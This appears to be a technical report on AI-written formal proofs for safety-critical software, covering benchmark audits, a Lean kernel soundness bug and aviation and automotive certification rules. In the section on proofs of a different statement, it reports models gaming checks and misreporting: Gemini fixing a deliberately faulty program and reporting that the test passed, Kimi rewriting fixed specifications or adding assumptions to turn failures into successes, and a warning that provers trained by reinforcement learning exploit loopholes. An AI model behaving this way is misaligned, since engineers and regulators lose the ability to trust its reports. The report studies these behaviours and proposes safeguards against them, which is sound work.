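### Two proofs about correct results

The campaign also produced two proofs that cover more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel meets RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. (The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) RFC 1950 is a stronger specification than the earlier Lean theorem about zlib because it also prescribes the format of the compressed data.

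In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To test whether the description itself is accurate, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest (roughly 850 programs) were known edge cases.

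Such a test is possible because anyone can run CPython. An engineer who formalises the care robot's stopping requirement has no robot that already behaves correctly to compare against. The approach would suit replacing an old controller that has a good safety record. Even then, random tests may miss the rare situations that matter most for safety, and the new controller would inherit any faults of the old one.

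### Finding bugs and certifying their absence

While trying to prove the libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET describes one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. On certain inputs, it wrote past the end of a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. A fuzzer finds such a bug only if it happens to generate one of those inputs, but a proof has to cover every possible input. The proof attempt therefore fails at the faulty line, just as the induction for version B fails on the case "now starting".

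A bug report requires much less trust than a proof, because anyone can run the real program on the suspicious input and see whether it crashes, even if the formal model that led to the input was partly wrong. Errors in the model waste some time on false alarms and may hide other bugs, but they can't invalidate a confirmed crash. A proof that no input causes a crash depends on the whole model and all its assumptions. The hundreds of bugs therefore show that attempting proofs is an excellent way to find faults, but they are little help in judging how far to trust the finished proofs.

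A theorem that a real bug can violate isn't vacuous. If Claude fails to prove a theorem because of a bug in the code and succeeds after the bug is fixed, engineers have more reason to believe that the theorem tests something than if the first attempt had succeeded.

Tolmach and Klaus also distinguish finding bugs from certifying code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but argue that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because Claude chose both the formal model and the properties. They add that a formal model can be useful without a finished proof, for example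 as a reference against which a fuzzer can compare the real program.

Safety teams can start cautiously by having a language model attempt proofs about their controller, fixing every fault they can reproduce, and leaving the proofs out of the assurance case until someone has reviewed the specification.

### Why a controller needs more than freedom from crashes

In some controllers, a crash is itself a hazard. If the steering backup crashes just after the main system fails, the driver may lose power steering completely. A memory error can be worse than a crash, because it can silently overwrite a value that another part of the program needs. Proving that crashes and memory errors cannot occur is useful for any controller, but a contract proof doesn't automatically rule them out. Frama-C's contract verifier checks for errors such as overflows only if the engineer switches on an extra option.

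Many dangerous software faults don't crash the program. For example, a controller could open a vehicle's doors at full speed while its program keeps running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, cases in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because the program doesn't visibly fail.

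The no-crash theorem can also be false for a safe controller, because stopping is sometimes the safest response. A programmer might make the door controller halt and apply the brakes when two speed sensors disagree. If the code does this through a failed assertion, the stop counts as a crash under the theorem. The engineers would have to specify for the prover which stops are deliberate.

### Timing

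The no-crash theorem has no time limit, so a program that takes an hour to process one input satisfies it as long as it eventually exits normally. Neither such a theorem nor a contract about the values before and after a function call covers the 0.2-second limit in the care robot's stopping requirement.

A specification can express time indirectly, as in Scania's steering fluid module. The module must issue a warning when the fluid level has been low for a specific amount of time, but it has no loop in which to wait, so it has to store information between calls, for instance a count of them. Suppose the warning is due after five seconds and the module is called every 10 milliseconds. A verifier can prove that the warning comes on the 500th consecutive call with a low level. If an overloaded processor calls the module only every 20 milliseconds, the warning comes after ten seconds, but the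 proof is still valid. The engineers need separate evidence that the scheduler calls the module on time.

A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a fluid warning, but a similar delay in the brake lights could cause a fatal crash. Model checkers such as UPPAAL can include clocks, as in the auto-hold study, but someone still has to measure or calculate how long the code takes to run on the actual processor.

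### Concurrency

The campaign's model of Linux runs one program with a single thread, so it carries out one instruction after another. But many safety failures, like the race in version B of the door controller, come from several things happening at once.

Patil and colleagues note that a Scania module is strictly sequential by itself but not as part of the whole system. Modules exchange values through a shared database, which the trial replaced with ordinary variables that nothing else could change. In a real truck, the brake light module might read the operating state, and another module might then update both the state and the voltage before the brake light module reads the voltage. The brake light module would then have an old state and a new voltage, a combination that never existed in the truck. The proof covers what the module does with this combination if the contract allows for it,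 but not whether the resulting decision suits the truck's actual condition.

The single-thread restriction probably matters less for such modules than for a web server. A fixed scheduler calls them in a known order, and engineers can make each module copy all its inputs at once before calculating. They would then have to verify the scheduler and the copying code, which are both small and shared by every module.

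### Hardware and everything below the proof

A proof about compiled code describes the exact instructions that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't introduce an error unnoticed, as it could with a proof about C. However, the proof covers only those instructions. If a user compiles the same library for another type of processor, the proof no longer applies, although any bugs that Claude fixed in the source code stay fixed.

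*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains how far the campaign's setup is from ordinary use. The campaign's programs run on RISC-V and use musl, a small version of the C library, which supplies basic functions such as text comparison. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a much larger C library that is loaded separately when the program starts. In musl for RISC-V, the text comparison function has 14 instructions, including four branches. The version glibc uses on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. Before a simple program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

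Leip's team, which began in mid-September 2026, published a proof about a complete x86 program with glibc at the end of October. The theorem covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, under several assumptions:

- The processor matches the specific one in the team's test machine.
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
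- Nobody has changed certain settings of glibc.

The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but limits what it may output in that time. A security engineer may accept this, because a program that fails before reading any input can hardly leak data. A truck's steering software has to start, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

An embedded controller may be easier to verify than a desktop program. Many controllers run one fixed program on one known processor, so the restriction to a particular sequence of instructions matters little. But hardware is more likely to malfunction in a truck than in an office, because heat, vibration or an unstable supply voltage can make a processor or sensor fail. OpenNET lists abnormal hardware behaviour, along with threads and dynamic linking, among the risks that the campaign does not formalise. Engineers usually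 handle hardware faults with duplicate components and self-tests. They can prove that the software reacts correctly to a failed self-test, but the proof can't show that the self-test will detect the fault.

Testing can still find bugs in the lower-level code that a proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every compiled Lean program. The theorem about zlib still held, but users of the program would have been exposed to the overflow.

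*Keel* (2026) describes a test of this kind that found no such gap. Keel is a small verified program inside the Linux kernel that checks proofs about code that users want to load there. Its proof assumes that the compiler and real memory behave as a formal description of C predicts. The developers ran Keel on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test found five bugs in an unverified checker for the same kind of proofs, including two that no other method had caught.

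## Audits of machine-checked proofs and of the checkers

The programmer who fuzzed the verified zlib found a bug in code that the proof did not cover. Other auditors have found faults in the proof checkers themselves, and many more in the statements that people prove.

### Reference specifications with errors

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks in Lean. Each task has a prose description and a human-written reference specification in formal language. In *ISOMORPHISM IS NOT ENOUGH*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents write their own specifications from the prose and try to prove them equivalent to the references. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When a proof failed, the agent had to explain which specification was at fault.

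The audit found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 references. Claude judged which references were wrong, but CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier study that used randomly generated tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

In 48 of the 80, the error comes from how Lean reads a formula. The most common type, with 15 cases, is an "and" where the author meant "if ... then". The train-door requirement could go wrong in the same way:

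```
∀ s, moving s → closed s
∀ s, moving s ∧ closed s
```

The first line is the original requirement, with `∀ s` standing for "in every state". The second line means that in every state the train is moving and its door is closed. No controller that ever stops the train can satisfy it, so the engineers would notice the mistake when the proof failed.

Missing brackets account for 12 cases and can be more dangerous. Suppose a moving train must have its door closed and must also sound an alarm if a sensor fails. An engineer writes `closed ∧ fault → alarm`. Lean groups this as `(closed ∧ fault) → alarm`, which is true whenever the door is open. Another 21 references misinterpret the task, for example by confusing the median of a list with the midpoint between its smallest and largest values.

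Lean had accepted all the reference specifications as well-formed, but CLEVER includes complete correctness proofs for only four tasks. Sosso and colleagues count 81 flawed tasks, including one with a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 identified 72 of them by comparing specifications but only 41 by trying to prove a program correct, so attempting the missing proofs would have exposed only about half of the errors. It completed proofs for 13 of the 17 flawed tasks whose specifications were too weak, compared with 20 of the other 64. Proof attempts were therefore worst at finding weak specifications, which are the errors that lead to false assurance.

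Comparing specifications also has a loophole. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either, they count as equivalent even when their requirements differ, and Claude proved two such equivalences.

### Arithmetic traps in mathematical benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean mathematics benchmarks, whose 13 published versions contain about 10,000 problems in total, many of them duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

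Neither number measures how often translations are wrong. Half of the 398 come from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concern the use of axioms. Most of the 4,833 are warnings that the tool could not rule out an arithmetic trap, such as division by zero, and many are probably harmless.

Lean uses default values in ordinary arithmetic too. Any number divided by zero is zero, and 2 − 3 is zero in the natural numbers. A vehicle travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If its brakes fail completely, a is zero, so the stopping distance in Lean is also zero. A theorem that the vehicle always stops in time could then hold for a vehicle with no brakes, unless the specification requires a to be positive.

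Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects and gave both versions to two specialised provers. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead of lowering them. A language model searched for mistranslations in a separate set of problems and found 91% of the labelled faults, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false.

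### Proofs of a different statement

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

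The post lists four questions to ask about any AI-written proof:

1. **Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** A short statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. To check the statement in the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines.
2. **Does the code compile?** Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.
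3. **Does the proof use only the stated axioms?** An extra axiom may assume what the proof is supposed to show.
4. **Does a second kernel agree?** A proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in another.

The Xena Project considers Axiom's successful proof the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. That is reasonable for a classification, because leaving out a group would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a successful proof is poor evidence that a safety requirement is stated correctly, because leaving out a condition usually makes the requirement easier to prove.

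Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release.

Safety practitioners discussed the same problem on the System Safety mailing list in January 2026. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned that a language model may rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are the same. He prefers DeepSeek and Kimi for mathematics because their displayed reasoning lets him see how they interpreted his question. Sherwood (2026) asked whether the displayed reasoning matches what the model did, and Jones replied that he had not paid particular attention to this. Engineers can avoid relying on the displayed reasoning by comparing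 the final theorem with the original requirement.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the essay that started the discussion, describes giving an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking for a test. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. Kimi behaved similarly in early runs by Sosso and colleagues, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes, so the researchers added a program that restores the original text.

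A person can also write the easier statement by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its Lean version was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof of it.

In the Shape of Code blog post *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs* (2026), Jones describes formal verification of software as N-version programming with two versions, one of which is called the specification. Either version can contain mistakes.

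### What a reader has to trust

Even when the statement is right, the proof depends on several pieces of software and on any axioms it uses:

| What the reader trusts | What can go wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets it accept an invalid proof | Recheck the proof with independently written kernels |
| Added axioms | An axiom is false or assumes the conclusion | List every axiom the proof uses |
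| Compiler | The proof relies on the result of compiled code, and the compiler has a bug | Look for the extra axiom this adds to the list |
| Interface and build tools | They report success for a proof the kernel never accepted | Rebuild from scratch and recheck the exported proof |
| Translation to solvers | The tool gives the solver the wrong formula, or the solver is wrong | Use a second solver or tool, where one exists |

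In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` marks a gap in a proof. Lean normally prints a warning, but other proofs can still use the unfinished theorem as if it were true. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and its output also shows whether the theorem or any result it uses relies on `sorry`. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. In Dafny and Verus, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, so engineers can search the code for that word to find unproved conditions.

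An unusual axiom may stand for an established result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025) estimates that each such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In a safety proof, an unusual axiom could be the assumption that two speed sensors are never wrong at the same time.

A bug outside the kernel has already affected published results. Before version 4.20, one of Lean's tactics could report success even though the kernel had not verified the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three purported proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a later bug, also outside the kernel, in how Lean handles text. It made a very short false proof look correct in the editor.

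### The kernel fault of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the famous Collatz conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which left out a check on one unusual kind of type definition. Lean's underlying logic was sound, but the kernel did not fully implement it.

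Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement, and the axiom list would show nothing unusual. But only metaprogramming, in which a program constructs Lean definitions, could trigger it, so an ordinary proof is very unlikely to have triggered it by accident.

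The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. That copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, for which a fix already existed. A third kernel, lean4lean, offered no protection either, because its developer had copied the part of the official kernel's design that contained the bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case of one catching an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Researchers found these mistakes by looking for bugs, not because someone had relied on a false proof, so Paulson's observation may still be correct, but the mistakes show that a second kernel can block real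 faults.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. This goes well beyond the partial proofs that existed for Lean's kernel earlier in the year. The consistency proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so it is not entirely independent of the older software.

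Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime. To reduce this risk, Lean's developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to affect both languages in the same way. These kernels do not yet scale to the largest proofs, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

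### Which faults matter more

Faulty statements are far more common than kernel faults. Half of CLEVER's references are faulty, and there were 13 overstated claims in the website's 26 files, though no kernel rejected any of them. These samples do not represent safety specifications, which may get more careful review, but no audit has found kernel faults at anything like this rate.

Kernel bugs exist, and AI is making them easier to find. Lean version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues, all found with AI adversarial testing (Lean, 2026). *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reports of provable falsehoods in another proof assistant, Agda, of which 74 were closed.

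A kernel bug can undermine every theorem, but fixing it and rerunning the proofs will show which ones still hold. Although a faulty statement affects only one requirement, rerunning its proof does not reveal the fault. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberate misstatement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version used subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 counted as a match for 20. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

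How often people hit kernel bugs by accident probably understates the risk from those bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that earns a reward. A bug that no human author would hit by chance matters more if a language model trained to get proofs accepted can search for it. Safety teams should run additional kernels, which takes little time for most projects, as con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. But they should spend most of their experts' time on reviewing the statements being proved.

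### Checks a safety team can run

A team can complete the first two checks before anyone writes a proof:

1. **Approve the statement.** The engineers responsible for the requirement review the theorem and every definition it uses, then put them in a file that the language model cannot edit.
2. **Test the statement on known cases.** The door requirement should hold for version C and fail for versions A and B. The team should also confirm that the train in the model can move, and look for divisions by zero and subtractions that stop at zero.
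3. **Rebuild the proof from scratch.** This should happen in a sandbox, since AI-written code could damage the machine, and with recorded tool versions. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem.
4. **List unfinished steps and assumptions.** The team should explain every non-standard axiom or `assume` in the assurance case, or remove it.
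5. **Compare the proved theorem with the approved one.** Lean's Comparator does this automatically. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes the approved statement, the proof and a list of permitted axioms as separate inputs.
6. **Recheck with current versions of independent kernels.** In Lean, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all the kernels that come with it. Users of solver-based tools usually have no equivalent, so they need other evidence that the tool is reliable.
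7. **Compare the theorem with the claim in the assurance case.** If the theorem is about the measured speed, the case should not claim that it covers the real speed.
8. **Repeat the checks after every change.** This includes updates to the proof assistant. Eight theorems on the website listed an additional axiom under the newest version of Lean, although nobody had edited their proofs.

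## What certification standards accept from a formal proof

A team that has run all of these checks still has to convince a regulator. Regulators work from published standards, which specify what evidence a project must produce and how far it may trust its tools. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules on formal proof. Its main software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises both, as does its European counterpart.

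### What a proof can replace in aircraft software

DO-178C sets stricter rules for software whose failure would do more harm. Level A covers software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D covers software whose failure would have minor effects. Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements for single functions, then into code. They test the code against its requirements with normal and abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot (2013) write in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

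DO-333 lets a formal proof replace some tests. Airbus had already done this for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, with special permission from the authorities. An engineer writes each function's low-level requirements as a contract, someone writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets its contract. Regulators therefore accepted proofs found largely by machine well before language models could write proofs.

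Before a proof can count, engineers must justify three things, one of which is that the method is sound. The page *Relation to safety standards* by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, quotes DO-333's rule that a formal analysis must never report a false property as true. HoarePrompt, the informal method that outperformed contracts on contest programs, sometimes accepts incorrect programs, so it could not count as formal analysis.

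The engineers must also justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If they proved version B of the door controller safe by assuming that the driver and a passenger never act at the same moment, an assessor would ask for evidence for that assumption.

Finally, they must show that what they proved about the source code still holds for the program on the aircraft. They could qualify the compiler, but this takes so much work that few projects do it. Airbus instead analyses the compiled code. Military Embedded Systems describes another check for SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. Engineers run the integration tests with the contracts switched on as live checks, so a compiler error would very probably make a check fail. They then repeat the tests without the contracts and compare the outputs.

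When engineers rely on tests, DO-178C also makes them measure which parts of the code the tests have run. That measurement means little for a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

- **Cover.** The engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs.
- **Complete.** They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. A solver can do much of this, as it did for Thomas's tables of train-door contexts, but it can't find a requirement that nobody wrote.
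- **Dataflow.** They show that each output depends only on the inputs it should depend on.
- **Extraneous.** They look for code that no requirement calls for. DO-333 insists on a review or some other non-formal analysis here, because no practical formal tool can find all such code.

The last two matter more when a language model writes the code, because the model may add something nobody asked for, such as the call that clears a truck's stored fault codes.

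Formal proof does not remove the need to test on the real hardware. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in prose, so it checks them with integration tests, which also cover timing and the behaviour of the hardware. Moy and Ledinot add that the errors found in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. A proof that the code meets its requirements can't reveal errors in the requirements themselves.

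Formal analysis saves work mainly when it is repeated across releases. Dassault-Aviation used it on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets to show that abnormal inputs could not break the software's internal assumptions. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and then saved about a person-month of manual work per release. A language model could reduce the set-up work, which would make proof worthwhile for software that changes less often.

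### Which tools a project has to qualify

Tool qualification is the process of showing that a project can rely on a tool's output without checking it. DO-330 sets the rules for aviation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official force, says that a project must qualify any tool that removes, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output.

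The amount of work depends on what the tool could do wrong. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out the tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks code, and the result justifies skipping other work, such as tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
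| Checks code, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. A proof tool that replaces tests belongs in the middle row. A language model whose code went into level A software unchecked would need TQL-1, which covers how the developers built the tool as well as how it performs. A current model seems very unlikely to meet those objectives.

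ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, similarly classifies a tool by whether a fault in it could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and by how likely the project is to prevent or detect that error. A tool whose errors the project is very likely to detect gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL 1, and needs no qualification. This level suits a language model whose output goes through a strong checker.

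IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes by their role. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can affect the executable program, a T2 tool can miss an error, and a T3 tool produces output that ends up in the program. A proof checker is T2. A language model that writes code would be T3 even if a checker follows it, so the project would need either evidence that the model meets its specification or some other way to control its errors, which the checker could provide. Europe's rail software standard uses the same three classes.

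### The case for leaving the language model unqualified

These rules suggest an argument that would let projects use language models now:

1. A project has to qualify a tool only if it relies on output that nobody has independently verified.
2. A checker fully verifies what the language model writes.
3. The project has qualified the checker.
4. The checker does not share the language model's mistakes.
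5. So the project doesn't have to qualify the language model.

Premise 1 has good support. Aircraft projects routinely use unqualified compilers because testing verifies the compiler's output. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, applied the same principle to AI tools in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities (EASA, 2026). EASA states that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a safety-related activity relies on output without such verification, the project should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach but is not a regulation, and "may" leaves the decision to the rules for each field.

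Premise 2 is much harder to satisfy because of the word "fully". DO-178C requires source code to meet the low-level requirements, fit the software architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard, trace back to requirements, and be accurate and consistent. Accuracy and consistency include the longest time the code can take and the memory it needs. A contract proof covers compliance with the low-level requirements and part of accuracy and consistency. Other tools can check coding rules or timing, and people have to review what is left. Amilon and colleagues combine several checkers in this way for truck code, regardless of who or what wrote it.

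Pothon notes that a project that qualifies a code generator may be able to skip some tests, because the qualification has already included equivalent ones. A project that instead verifies the output of an unqualified generator cannot skip tests on that basis. For a language model, any reduction in testing therefore has to come from the proof and covers only what the proof establishes.

Premise 3 runs into a practical problem. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, which summarises a study from 2014 to 2016, reports that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, by Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, describes an exercise, on which no aircraft depended, that tried two approaches with the model checker Kind 2. The first was to prepare a qualification package for the whole tool. The second was to have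 Kind 2 write out a proof of each result for a small separate program to check, so that only the small program would need qualification. The second approach takes much less work, but every result needs a proof short enough to check.

The same approach would suit a language model that writes proofs for a small kernel to check. However, qualification does not guarantee that the kernel is sound. At TQL-5, the project runs black-box tests of the tool against its stated requirements. These tests would probably have missed the Lean kernel fault of July 2026, because only very unusual definitions triggered it. At TQL-4, which applies to proofs that replace tests at levels A and B, qualification also covers how the developers built the tool.

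Running several kernels would protect better against such faults, but it may earn no formal credit. Pothon argues that if one unqualified tool earns no credit, several don't either. He admits that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files. He also says that his paper gives only his own view, because the industry group that discussed the question could not agree.

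For premise 4, DO-330 suggests having separate people develop the two tools or using a different technical method for each. A language model and a proof kernel use very different technical methods. An assessor might still question their independence if the only kernel checking Claude's proofs were con-leche, the Lean kernel that Claude wrote. The older official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which would answer much of that concern.

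### How the argument changes with the artefact

The argument works best for code that a language model writes to a specification engineers have approved. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes FORGE, a method in which the engineer writes the specification, a language model writes Java within strict limits, and a model checker called FDR4 compares the two. The paper presents the result as evidence towards certification and lists what else a project needs: records of the process, tool qualification, validation of the requirements, independence, configuration management and a review of the assurance case.

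If the language model also wrote the specification, a successful proof shows only that the model's output meets a specification that is itself unverified. DO-178C already requires engineers to review low-level requirements against the high-level ones, so they can verify the specification by doing that review properly. A tool like claimcheck could help them find mistakes, but its result could not replace the review unless they qualified claimcheck too.

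The argument fails for hazard lists, because nobody can check that a list is complete. But a tool that a project does not use to show compliance needs no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Engineers could therefore finish their own hazard analysis and then ask a language model what they have missed. Any hazard it adds is a benefit, and the safety case does not depend on its list being complete. This stops being true if the engineers do less of their own analysis because they expect the model to fill the gaps.

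### Independence, traceability and changing models

The blogger leocamello explains in *DO-178C Traceability* that, at higher levels, DO-178C requires more verification by someone or something other than the developer. A proof checker can meet this condition for code. It is less clear whether a second copy of the same language model can, because the standard is older than these models. The gift-card trial, in which two separate readers and three code-writing models made the same mistake, is a good reason to say it cannot.

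Traceability means that an assessor can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the evidence that it works, and from the code back to the requirement. A language model can easily produce a table of these links, but someone has to check that they are real. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) warns that engineers often reconstruct the reasons for a design shortly before certification instead of recording them at the time. It proposes that a named person take responsibility for each statement as it enters the project's records. Language models make this more important because they can write a convincing reason for almost any decision after it has been made.

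A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may replace it between releases. This causes fewer problems if the project stores the program and the proof instead of regenerating them from the prompt, because anyone can then rerun the checker and get the same result. If a newer model rewrites the code for each release, engineers must repeat the reviews, the compiler analysis and the hardware tests, and lose much of the saving that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation found. It is usually better to have the model change as little of the code as possible.

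When a proof is too long to review in full, an assessor can review the theorem and its assumptions instead, provided that a qualified checker can handle a proof of that size. Nobody could review all of Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, just as nobody reads every step an automatic solver takes.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent guidance covers AI inside the product, such as a neural network that helps a pilot, and rarely addresses language models that help write ordinary software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, separates the two uses. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI that runs in the safety system, and B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development. A model that writes the door controller's code would probably be at B1, since the finished controller makes decisions automatically.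 The report also says that mature safety standards did not yet cover AI and that some forbade it.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still a draft. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety systems, says that an appendix will cover how to classify and qualify AI tools. The appendix could be the first international text to directly address the qualified-checker argument. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from the same workshop, considers whether a tool with probabilistic output can ever qualify and concludes that a person has to stay involved until the standard changes.

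EASA's rulemaking has mostly been about AI in aviation systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency's November 2025 proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves generative AI for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds other AI techniques and more advanced automation. The agency also has separate work on trustworthy AI tools, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists for 2024 to 2027. For now, the paragraph on tools in EASA's September 2026 paper is the most useful statement for an engineer who wants to use a language model.

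In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to manufacturers. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that no FAA rule or circular covers aircraft designed with AI. The consultancy expects the agency to hold such aircraft to the same existing safety requirements as any other design.

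No regulator or manufacturer appears to have published a case in which a proof written by a language model earned certification credit. Companies seldom publish their certification evidence, so an unpublished case could exist. Suppliers are preparing for such cases. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs. The first case will probably involve a small function at one of the lower levels, with contracts written by engineers, a proof tool that already has a qualification package, and all the usual tests on the hardware.
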